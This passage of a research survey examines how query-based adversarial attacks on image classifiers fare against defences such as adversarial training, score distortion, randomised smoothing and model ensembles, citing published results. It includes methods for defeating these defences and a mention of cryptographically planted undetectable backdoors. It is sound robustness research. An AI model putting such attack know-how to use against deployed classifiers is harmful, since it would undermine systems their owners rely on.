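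An ε of 0.05 is 12.75/255, more than three times the 4/255 that Djilani and colleagues used to attack adversarially trained networks. Any gap between the rates in these tables and the rates on defended networks at 4/255 is therefore partly due to the smaller budget, not just the defence.

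## In what ways can a defence stop a query attack?

A query attack succeeds only if an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, the classifier's outputs guide the search to it, and the attacker can send enough queries to find it. All three conditions usually hold for undefended classifiers. A defence has to remove at least one of them, and which one it removes largely determines whether an attacker with more knowledge can get round it.

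### The linear example, defended

In the two-feature example, the margin started at 1.2, the weights were 2 and −1, and each feature could change by at most 0.5. The attacker succeeded on the fourth query.

Suppose the owner retrains the classifier so that the weights become 1 and −0.5 while the margin stays at 1.2. The margin can now fall by at most 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, to 0.45. No allowed change to the input can then alter the classification, even if the attacker knows both weights exactly and can make unlimited queries. Halving every score wouldn't achieve this, because the margin would halve too. Adversarial training aims for this kind of protection.

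Now suppose the owner keeps the weights 2 and −1 but distorts the reported margin. The simplest version of AAA, the score-altering defence described earlier, uses the following rule, which Fu and colleagues give in their paper:

$$L_{\text{reported}} = 2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L .$$

The constant $\tau$ is the length of each interval over which the reported margin falls as the true margin rises. With $\tau = 3$, the service reports any true margin $L$ from 0 up to 3 as $3 - L$.

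| Input | True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| First feature up by 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Second feature up by 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| First up by 0.5, second down by 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The attacker concludes that the first feature should go up and the second down, and ends at the worst permitted point. The adversarial example is in the opposite corner. An attacker who suspects the trick can find the example by keeping the changes that raise the reported margin, a weakness that Fu and colleagues say emerged from reviewers' feedback. A label-only attacker doesn't need to suspect the trick, because the defence doesn't change any labels. With two features, the attacker could also ignore the scores and try all four corners, but a picture has far too many corners for that.

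Finally, suppose the scores are accurate but the owner blocks the account after two queries. The attacker has seen the original margin and the effect of raising the first feature, so they know to lower that feature. This only reduces the margin to 0.2. They must guess which direction to move the second feature, and will be right half the time. Defences that monitor queries work this way. An attacker with a good surrogate may already know both directions and need no queries.

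Gray-box access can therefore help an attacker against two of the three defences. An attacker who knows the design can undo a distortion of the scores, and one who has a surrogate or similar data can make up for missing queries. But if no adversarial example exists, knowing the design, the training data or even the weights is useless.

### The limit set by full knowledge

Let $S^*$ be the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within ε, and $S_q$ the share on which some attacker succeeds with $q$ queries. Then, for the same classifier and the same ε,

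$$S_q \le S^* ,$$

because a search can't find what isn't there. An attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power could reach $S^*$ by checking every permitted input. If a defence really brings $S^*$ down to 10%, no query attack can succeed on more than 10% of inputs, whatever else the attacker knows.

Nobody can compute $S^*$ for a large network, so researchers instead run a white-box attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes the same projected steps as a gradient-estimating query attack but uses the exact gradient. Its success rate, like $S_q$, is only a lower bound on $S^*$, so it can be lower than $S_q$.

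White-box attacks usually succeed more often than black-box attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to check that this holds and, if it doesn't, to look at the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded. Researchers still routinely make this check. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its defended network kept higher accuracy under Square Attack than under any of three white-box attacks, and treats this as a sign that the defence isn't merely hiding its gradients.

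### Hidden gradients

A service can hide its gradient by rounding its output. In the linear example, suppose the service rounds the margin to the nearest whole number. The original input and both small test changes then return 1. The slope of the rounded margin is zero almost everywhere, so a white-box attacker who follows it makes no progress, and neither does a query attacker who estimates it from steps of 0.1. But an attacker who takes a larger step, lowering the first feature by the full 0.5, sees the reported margin drop to 0, keeps the change, and then succeeds by raising the second feature. A white-box attacker could do better still by taking the gradient of the margin before rounding.

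Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from a defence's design. They describe three causes. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others make random choices, so the gradient from one run does not reliably predict the gradient in the next. Others pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. Seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on one of these effects. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

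Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031. They also reported that examples transferred from a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, a warning that the 80% figure was too high. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defence using the real encoding to compute each output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

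Query attacks can also reveal that a defence hides gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues took an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and attacked it in the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 2.5. One run of PGD left 69.2% accuracy, and 100 runs from different starting points left 36.0%. Square Attack left 2.4% after a single run of at most 10,000 queries. Square Attack did better than PGD, which uses full knowledge of the network, but the PGD result is not the limit of what an attacker with full knowledge can do.

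Some query attacks do less well. The same network kept 32.4% accuracy under Bandits and 94.9% under SignHunter. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that SignHunter tries only changes of equal size to every pixel, which are a small part of what an ℓ2 budget allows. Mahmood and colleagues note that a form of gradient masking can neutralise score-based attacks too. The rounding example would suggest this for attacks that rely on small steps.

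The problem didn't end with the defences of 2018. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested defences that compress and rebuild each picture before an ImageNet network classifies it. One of the compression models, Hyperprior, gave these results at an ε of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 78.73% |
| PGD through the defence and classifier, with full knowledge | 78.72% |
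| PGD on the classifier alone, unaware of the defence | 27.16% |
| PGD using the gradients of a network trained to imitate the defence | 0.02% |

Attackers who didn't know about the defence seemed to do better than those who knew it fully. When Räber and colleagues replaced the defence's gradient with random noise, PGD did about equally badly, so the gradient had carried no useful information. They call the attacker in the last row gray-box, which means it knows about the defence and can run it but can't compute its gradients. All of these attackers had the classifier's own gradients, so none was a query attacker, but the reversal has the same cause as in the MNIST test.

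Another way to catch a failing attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. At an ε of 255/255, the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a ballot-reading network kept 16% accuracy under one gradient attack at this ε. The paper attributes this to gradient masking under the standard loss function.

A defence can sometimes keep even a determined attacker from finding the adversarial examples that exist. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, construct a task in which finding one requires breaking a cryptographic scheme. Each input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input must forge a new signature, which is possible by exhaustive search but, under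 standard assumptions, not in any feasible time. Garg and colleagues also build a version in which the classifier must always give a label. They leave open whether anything similar can work for image classification, where photographs don't come with signatures.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use cryptography to show that a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example that is easy to find with a secret key. No efficient test can tell this classifier from a robust one. Therefore, even if a classifier withstands every feasible attack, this can't prove, in general, that it has no adversarial examples.

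### How many queries match full knowledge?

With unlimited queries, an attacker could in principle learn everything about how a classifier responds. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) count the queries an attacker needs to cause errors on half the share of inputs that full knowledge would allow (η/2 instead of η), with a 99% chance of success over the random choice of training set.

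Their gray-box attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true label of every input and the training algorithm, but not the training examples or any random choices made in training. If training involves no randomness, an attacker who also had the training examples could train an identical copy of the classifier and would need no queries. Each query returns one of two labels. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every possible input.

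The main theorem gives a minimum number of queries $q$:

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1 - \kappa}{P_{\max}} .$$

Here κ is the permitted chance of failure, and $P_{\max}$ is the highest chance that any single rule fixed in advance reaches half the full-knowledge success on a newly trained classifier. With $q$ two-way answers, the attacker can choose among at most $2^q$ rules, and each rule works on at most a share $P_{\max}$ of the classifiers that training could produce. Together, the rules must work on a share of at least $1 - \kappa$. If no rule works on more than one classifier in a thousand and κ is 0.01, then $2^q$ must be at least 990, so the attacker needs at least ten queries.

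Classifiers whose decision boundaries vary a lot from one training set to another are harder to attack. Głuch and Urbanke compare two ways of separating points on two parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a jagged boundary shaped by local examples, so learning one stretch of it reveals little about the rest. They prove that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line instead, the attacker can find two points on it by binary search and join them, however many training examples there were.

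They also study a small neural network that separates two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which can be described with about $d^2$ numbers, so they expect an attacker to need at most about $d^2$ queries. They prove that the attacker needs at least a number of queries proportional to $d$, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors, and they conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. In both this proof and the nearest-neighbour one, the attacker must reach a share $1 - \lambda$ of the success possible with full knowledge of the model. The theorems don't specify how large $\lambda$ is, so neither result alone rules out reaching half of that success with far fewer queries.

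Another of their theorems links security to accuracy. If errors are spread evenly enough across possible training sets, an attack needs at least $\log_2(\eta / 3C\delta)$ queries, where δ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and $C$ measures how uneven the errors are. For a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs (δ = 0.01) and open to attack on all of them (η = 1), with $C = 1$, the guaranteed minimum is only about five queries. Guaranteeing 1,000 queries would require an error rate below $2^{-1000}$.

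Some related theory changes the attacker's goal or counts a resource other than queries. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a perfect attacker, who must find an adversarial example whenever one exists. They also show that for some simple families of classifiers, an outsider can't certify robustness with any finite number of queries. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, count computing power instead. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders with up to roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, or a defence that withstands all attackers with up to roughly the square root of the defender's. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two holds for recognising photographs.

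*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) shows how to reconstruct a network with a single hidden layer from its answers to queries, which would give a query attacker white-box access. The paper suggests that services could one day limit each user's queries based on the minimum number needed for reconstruction, and that adding the right kind of noise to the answers might make reconstruction provably hard.

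A service could not set such a limit from the existing theorems. Their minimum query counts do not cover deep networks trained on photographs, and they assume an attacker who sees only labels and wants a rule that works for every input. The service would need to know how many queries an attack takes for one given input, which Głuch and Urbanke treat as a separate question. For undefended ImageNet networks, that number is often around a hundred.

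## Do the attacks work against classifiers trained to resist them?

Adversarial training, one of the most widely used defences, is meant to remove the adversarial examples themselves. Djilani and colleagues report that it cut Square Attack's success rate from 79% to 16% in a matched comparison on ImageNet. Two other studies report success rates of 56% or more against adversarially trained networks, but they allowed larger changes to the image and many more queries.

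### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low score. Adversarial training uses the same loss but measures it at the worst permitted version of each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big] .$$

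The attacker's problem is the inner maximization, and the trainer's is the outer minimization. For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Madry and colleagues made this procedure standard in 2017.

A linear classifier shows what a network learns from adversarial training. A feature with value $x_i$ and weight $w_i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the margin, and an attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ can take away $\epsilon |w_i|$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and two features have positive weights. The first usually has the value 0.9, so it still helps after an attack, which can lower it only to 0.4. The second usually has the value 0.3, which helps on clean inputs, but an attack can lower it to −0.2, where it counts against the true class. Adversarial training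 therefore gives the second feature little or no weight.

Giving up useful but fragile features lowers accuracy. Zheng and colleagues list an accuracy of 76.13% on clean ImageNet pictures for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 64.02% and 54.53% for versions trained against changes of 4/255 and 8/255.

PGD doesn't always find the worst permitted input, so a trained network can still have adversarial examples that training missed. Training on weak attacks can also cause gradient masking. Djilani and colleagues describe an early study in which training on small perturbations had this effect, and a black-box attack got past the defence when its perturbation budget was doubled. Training on larger perturbations gave better protection.

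*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji et al., 2018) describes an early query attack that estimates gradients from a classifier's scores, and reports that it was very effective even against adversarially trained networks. Those networks classified small MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, so the result is weak evidence about the large ImageNet networks that came later.

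### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To estimate how many adversarial examples still fool a classifier trained to resist them, researchers usually run AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network; and Square Attack. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so every defence faces the same test. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, using an ε of 4/255 for ImageNet.

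AutoAttack's success rate, like PGD's, is only a lower bound on $S^*$, the share of inputs that have an adversarial example. Three of its four attacks use the network's weights, so comparing its success rate with that of a query attack on the same network suggests how much less often an attacker succeeds without the weights.

### A matched comparison

Djilani and colleagues ran thirteen attacks on two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one adversarially trained, so architecture couldn't explain differences in the results. They used the same 5,000 ImageNet images as RobustBench and an ε of 4/255. Nine of the attacks only transfer examples from a surrogate, and the other four query the target. Square Attack and SignFlip had up to 1,000 queries per image. BASES attacks a weighted group of ten surrogates and adjusts the weights based on the target's outputs. TREMBA trains a network to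 generate perturbations, then uses about 4,000 queries to search the perturbations the network can produce.

They then attacked eight more defended networks from RobustBench, including Swin-L, a transformer that was first in the ranking at the time.

| Attack | Vanilla ResNet-50 | Trained ResNet-50 | Trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 79.04% (uncertain) | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.29% | 1.65% |
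| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| AutoAttack | – | 43.84% | 25.98% |

The transfer attacks did no better than the hybrids, with between 1% and 3% on the trained ResNet-50.

Square Attack's 79.04% is uncertain because Djilani and colleagues give it as the rate on the vanilla network at 4/255, but also report a rate of 79% after raising ε to 16/255 and doubling the queries. Their appendix lists exact rates for most of the other attacks but not for Square Attack. The 79% at 16/255 is probably the rate on the trained network, because it would be far too low for a vanilla one. Javeri and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on 99.47% of pictures against a vanilla ResNet-50 with a smaller ε and only 1,000 queries. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence, or one may be a mistake. Djilani and colleagues separately report that Square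 Attack succeeded on more than 40% of pictures against the vanilla network at 4/255, so the fall to 16% is large either way.

Training a network to resist attacks lowers its clean accuracy, but it still classifies more pictures correctly under Square Attack than an undefended network does. If the two networks start from the clean accuracies that Zheng and colleagues list, the trained one classifies about 54% of pictures correctly under attack. The undefended one classifies about 16% correctly, or at most 46% if the attack's success rate against it was only just above 40%.

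Quadrupling the computation barely helped the hybrids. TREMBA's success rate reached 5.24% on the ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, and BASES stayed below 3%. A larger ε helped TREMBA much more, raising its success rate to 9.52% at 8/255 and 32.67% at 16/255. Doubling the queries at 16/255 added another five percentage points.

### Fewer adversarial examples, and harder to find

A query attack can fail on a network trained to resist attacks because no adversarial example exists or because the search misses one. AutoAttack's results allow a rough estimate of each effect. On undefended networks, white-box attacks succeed on practically every picture, so Square Attack succeeded on about 79% of the pictures that have adversarial examples. On the ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of pictures. If Square Attack had succeeded on 79% of those, its success rate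 would have been about 35%, but it was 16%. By this estimate, the fall from 79% to 35% is due to fewer pictures having adversarial examples, and the fall from 35% to 16% is due to a harder search.

Square Attack's success rate was a fairly steady 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's on the seven networks trained to resist attacks for which Djilani and colleagues report both. From the weakest network, a ResNet-18, to Swin-L, AutoAttack's rate falls from 50.53% to 25.98% and Square Attack's from 20.58% to 8.65%. The RobustBench ranking is therefore a decent guide to how well networks resist this query attack, although it mainly measures resistance to attackers with full knowledge of the network.

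The best networks in the study rank highest because of their training, which included extensive pre-training and many random alterations to the training images. Differences in size among them matter much less. Square Attack does equally well against Swin-L and Swin-B, although Swin-L has more than twice as many parameters.

Square Attack probably struggles against these networks because fewer pictures have an adversarial example within ε, as AutoAttack's lower success rate indicates. Djilani and colleagues suggest instead that the networks' decision boundaries differ from the surrogate's, but that can't be the reason, since Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate.

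### Attackers with a trained surrogate

BASES and TREMBA beat Square Attack on the undefended network but do far worse on the adversarially trained ones. All their surrogates were undefended, so they directed the search towards fragile features that an adversarially trained network doesn't rely on. Square Attack gets its directions from the target's own scores, so it doesn't have this problem.

Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. For BASES and TREMBA, these included Swin-B, which comes from the same research group as Swin-L and had the same kind of training.

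| Attack and target | Vanilla surrogates | Trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| BASES, vanilla ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| TREMBA, vanilla ResNet-50 | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| BASES, trained ResNet-18 | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| TREMBA, trained ResNet-18 | 4.06% | 10.58% |
| BASES, trained Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| TREMBA, trained Swin-L | 1.25% | 4.40% |

BASES overtakes Square Attack on Swin-L, succeeding 12.55% of the time against 8.65%, when the gray-box attacker knows that the target is adversarially trained and has a similar network to use as a surrogate. No other attack without access to the weights did as well against Swin-L in the study. Choosing surrogates to suit the defence is a mild form of adaptive attack. BASES still succeeds only about half as often as AutoAttack, which uses the weights.

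A wrong guess about the defence can sharply reduce an attack's success rate. Against an undefended target, BASES falls from 81% to 18% when the attacker uses surrogates trained to resist attacks, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended may need to try both kinds of surrogate.

To find out why the match matters, Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 pictures. Networks trained to resist attacks had gradients closer to each other's than to those of vanilla networks, even when their architectures were very different. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Networks trained to resist attacks relied mainly on frequencies that vanilla networks ignored, and adversarial examples transferred best between networks with the same kind of training.

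A classifier that combines an adversarially trained network with a vanilla one has some of the weaknesses of each. One of the nine targets was of this kind, and AutoAttack had its lowest success rate against it, 25.48%. But BASES with vanilla surrogates succeeded on 4.77% of pictures, nearly four times the rate on Swin-L.

Surrogates can also help an attacker narrow the search. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that every gradient an attacker might use is a combination of at most one direction per class, which for ImageNet means at most 1,000 directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Their method learns a small set of useful directions from a reference network and 9,000 pictures that the target need not have seen, then restricts existing query attacks to those directions. On an ordinarily trained bird classifier, this cut HopSkipJump's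 median ℓ2 distance from 2.64 to 0.82.

They also found that perturbations made for an adversarially trained network were more concentrated in a few directions than those made for vanilla networks. This might help attackers, since a smaller space takes fewer queries to search. But the attacker has to find the right directions first, and the results with BASES suggest that an adversarially trained reference network would help more with this than a vanilla one.

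### Why two studies report much higher rates

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) attacked two of the same trained networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and reports success rates of 56% to 70% for Square Attack. Zheng and colleagues report that some attacks succeeded on more than 70% of pictures under every defence tested, including adversarial training. The three studies differ in almost every setting.

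| | Djilani and colleagues | Tariolle and Yger | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 4/255 | 8/255 | 0.03 (7.65/255) |
| Query budget | 1,000 for Square Attack | 10,000 or 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Pictures | 5,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| What counts as success | Any change of label | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
| Highest rate on a trained network | 20.58% | 70% | Over 70% |

Djilani and colleagues seem to have counted successes only among pictures the network had classified correctly, as Tariolle and Yger did, so the difference between their definitions matters less than it seems to. Djilani and colleagues define success as any change in the network's answer, which could include pictures it already had wrong. But AutoAttack's success rate on the ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks was 43.84%. If that rate applies only to the 64.02% of pictures the network classified correctly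 before the attack, its accuracy would fall to 36%, close to the 34.96% that RobustBench lists.

The perturbation budget matters much more. Tariolle and Yger allowed 8/255, twice the RobustBench limit, and their counts imply that Square Attack succeeded on 56% to 58% of pictures against the trained ResNet-50. When these results are combined with the figures from Djilani and colleagues, the success rate rises with ε, from 16% at 4/255 to 56% to 58% at 8/255 and, if the 79% does belong to the trained network, 79% at 16/255.

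The number of queries has a smaller effect than ε. Tariolle and Yger found that attacks on most pictures on the trained ResNet-50 either succeeded within 100 queries or failed after the whole budget. Of the 50 pictures, 21 or 22 attacks failed and 9 or 10 fell in between, so about 18 (36%) succeeded within 100 queries at 8/255. That is more than twice the share that Square Attack managed at 4/255 with 1,000 queries. The larger ε therefore accounts for at least half of the gap between 16% and 56%, and the larger query budget for at most half. These shares are rough because there were only 50 pictures.

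Tariolle and Yger mainly tested a way to make attacks more efficient. An untargeted attack can waste queries by drifting from one wrong class to another, so their method lets the attack run briefly, then commits it to whichever wrong class has the highest score. This raised Square Attack's success rate from 81% to 94% on a standard ResNet-50. It made no significant difference on networks trained to resist attacks, and neither did targeting, from the start, the wrong class the attack would end up in. They explain that committing to a class helps with images of medium difficulty, and that few images are of medium difficulty for these networks.

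Tariolle and Yger call the surviving pictures "genuinely infeasible", which goes further than their evidence, because a random search can fail even when a successful attack exists. At 4/255, AutoAttack fools the same ResNet-50 on nearly three times as many pictures as Square Attack does. They also ran Square Attack with a loss that considers only the true class, because the usual margin loss already tracks the strongest rival class. On an undefended ResNet-50 with 15,000 queries, this change lowered the success rate from 98.7% to 85.0%, so the ordinary Square Attack might do better than 56% against the ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks.

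The results from Zheng and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Two label-only attacks, RayS and another random search called SFA, had success rates above 70% under every defence, and the rate for MCG, the best score-based attack, was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50. But three other label-only attacks reached only around 40%, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed to fool the defended network even once.

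One of the two trained targets was weak, which partly explains the attacks' success. It was trained against changes of only 1/255, while the attacks could make changes more than seven times as large. The other came from a set of networks trained either in the ℓ2 norm or against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and Zheng and colleagues don't specify which. If it was the 8/255 network, the attacks stayed within the range it was trained for, and a success rate above 70% would be surprising, especially because they describe the attacks as targeted, which is harder.

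The larger ε, the hundredfold query budget and the weak target all favour the attacker, but it isn't clear that they fully explain the difference in results. Running RayS on Djilani and colleagues' ResNet-50, first with their limits and then with those of Zheng and colleagues, would show how much of the difference remains unexplained.

The two high-scoring studies do agree on how training changes an attack. Zheng and colleagues found that fewer attacks succeeded on networks trained to resist them, but those that did took about as many queries as on an undefended network. This fits the pictures in the smaller study on which attacks either succeeded at once or never did. Adding random noise to each input instead made attacks take more queries, but they succeeded almost as often. AAA, the defence that distorts scores, greatly reduced the success rate of score-based attacks.

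### Defences that come with a proof

AutoAttack can only give a lower bound on $S^*$. Certified defences give an upper bound by proving that some inputs have no adversarial example within a given distance. The retrained two-feature classifier had such a proof, but the exact calculation it relied on isn't feasible for a large network.

Randomised smoothing gets round this by changing what the classifier does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier $g$ from any existing classifier $f$. It returns the label that $f$ gives most often when the input has random Gaussian noise added to it:

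$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p$, which is more than a half. When an attacker moves the input by a distance $d$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $d$ too. If $d$ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the label can't lose much of its probability. In the worst case, $p$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above a half as long as $d$ is less than

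$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

For example, if σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.98, $R$ is about 0.51. An attacker who moves the input by 0.5 in the worst possible direction can reduce the label's probability only to 52%, so $g$ still returns that label.

This argument holds regardless of what the attacker knows. Inside the radius, an attacker with the weights, the training data, σ and unlimited queries does no better than one who guesses. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label on 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so the smoothed classifier's accuracy under any attack within that radius is at least about 49%.

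The guarantee applies to the label the classifier gives most often across all possible noise, and the owner can only estimate that label. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and the resulting certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. A service that adds noise once and returns the resulting label has no such guarantee for each answer.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is also very small compared with the changes allowed in the attacks above. In a 224-by-224 colour picture, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, twelve times the radius. Spread evenly over all the values, a distance of 0.5 changes each by only about a third of one brightness step. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker with the full budget that Djilani and colleagues allowed.

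A certificate doesn't show whether changes larger than its radius can fool the classifier. A picture may have an adversarial example just outside the radius, or none within several times that distance, and only an attack can reveal one that exists. Some changes that people would barely notice are well outside the radius. For example, turning a single black pixel white is an ℓ2 change of 1.73, more than three times the radius.

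*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses changes of this kind in a query attack. The attacker paints thin coloured strokes over about 2% of the picture, rather than altering every pixel slightly, and keeps adjusting them according to the classifier's scores. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of pictures against an undefended ResNet-50 within 10,000 rounds of queries. Strokes that contrast with the picture behind them are far outside both an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so an owner can't learn from the certificate or a high place on RobustBench how well the classifier would resist them.

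## Do they work when inputs are transformed or several models vote?

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. Other defenses leave the weights alone and either transform each input before classifying it or compare the outputs of several classifiers on the same input. Query attackers who ignore the transformation do much worse, but if it is simple, those who know it usually recover most of their lost performance. Keeping part of the transformation secret stops attackers who rely on a surrogate model, but not those who can query the system.

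### What the classifier receives

If a system applies a preprocessor $t$ before its classifier $f$, the user gets $f(t(x))$, so any two inputs that $t$ turns into the same image get the same answer. Cropping discards the edges, and resizing replaces each group of pixels with one of them or with a weighted average. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail. Denoisers and neural compressors are networks that rebuild an image from a reduced version of it, and they tend to lose small adversarial changes. Random transformation defences pick new operations for every query, so the same input can get different answers.

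Rounding is one example of how a preprocessor can keep a query attack from getting useful feedback. Suppose the two features in the earlier example are 0.9 and 0.6, so the margin is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, as before. The service now rounds each feature to the nearest whole number before classifying.

| Input | Features sent | Features after rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.6 | 1, 1 | 1 |
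| First feature up by 0.1 | 1.0, 0.6 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Second feature up by 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| First feature down by 0.45 | 0.45, 0.6 | 0, 1 | −1 |

The two test steps of 0.1, which revealed the signs of both weights before rounding, now reveal nothing. But an attacker who knows about the rounding would try a step large enough to cross a threshold, and lowering just the first feature by slightly more than 0.4 fools the classifier. Without rounding, the attacker had to move both features by more than 0.4. Rounding therefore makes this classifier harder to fool for an attacker who doesn't know about it and easier for one who does.

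When several models vote, an attacker has to fool enough of them with the same change, which is hard only if the models have different weaknesses. Buffer Zones (BUZz) gives each of its models a different fixed, secret transformation of the input and rejects the input as adversarial unless they all agree on a label. The Odds Are Odd (Odds) adds noise to many copies of the input and rejects it if the scores shift in a way typical of adversarial examples. An attack on either defence succeeds only if it produces a wrong label rather than a rejection. Both defences also reject some ordinary pictures.

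### A surrogate trained on the defence's own labels

In 2020, Mahmood and colleagues tested BUZz, Odds and seven other defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of operations such as swirling, zooming and JPEG compression. ComDefend and Feature Distillation compress each picture. A distribution classifier classifies each picture using many randomly resized copies of it. ADP trains three networks to make different mistakes, while ECOC combines networks that each predict part of a code for the class. k-Winner-Take-All (k-WTA) changes the network's internal functions, which breaks up the gradient.

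The attacker trains a surrogate on labels from the defended system and then attacks the surrogate. Training takes four rounds. Between rounds, the attacker adds an altered copy of every picture and asks for its label, so the set doubles three times. An attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would need about 400,000 labels, and one who starts with 1% of them about 4,000. The attacker needs these labels only once, and each adversarial example then takes a single submission. The attacker gets no feedback on the picture under attack. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely on such feedback, including Square Attack and RayS, because even slight randomness in a defence can disrupt them, so the study didn't test how they would do.

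They report how many more adversarial examples each defence resists than a vanilla network. The table shows their CIFAR-10 figures converted into success rates for MIM, the gradient method that worked best against the vanilla network. In the "no queries" column, the attacker has all the training data with its original labels. The other columns show the share of the training data held by an attacker who queries the target. BaRT-4 is BaRT with four transformations, and BUZz-8 is BUZz with eight models.

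| Target | No queries | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 61.6% | 20.7% | 40.3% | 57.4% | 60.8% | 74.1% |
| k-WTA | 61.5% | 22.5% | 66.1% | 81.5% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| ADP | 61.5% | 26.9% | 58.8% | 77.3% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| BaRT-4 | 55.5% | 26.7% | 47.5% | 53.8% | 54.3% | 55.7% |
| Odds | 38.3% | 10.3% | 24.2% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.2% |
| BUZz-8 | 10.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 7.4% |

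When the attacker had all the training data, seven of the nine defences on each dataset improved on the undefended network by less than 25 percentage points under every attack method. The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were BUZz-8, which gained 66.7 points against MIM, and Odds, which gained 31.9. On Fashion-MNIST, they were BUZz-8, which gained 80.9 points, and BaRT, whose six-transformation version gained 30.6. Odds gained only 2.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. k-WTA and ADP did worse than no defence.

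The amount of training data the attacker had mattered about as much as the defence. An attacker with 1% of the training set fooled the undefended network on only 20.7% of pictures, half the rate that an attacker with the full set achieved against the Odds defence. A defence tested only against attackers with little data could look strong without adding any protection.

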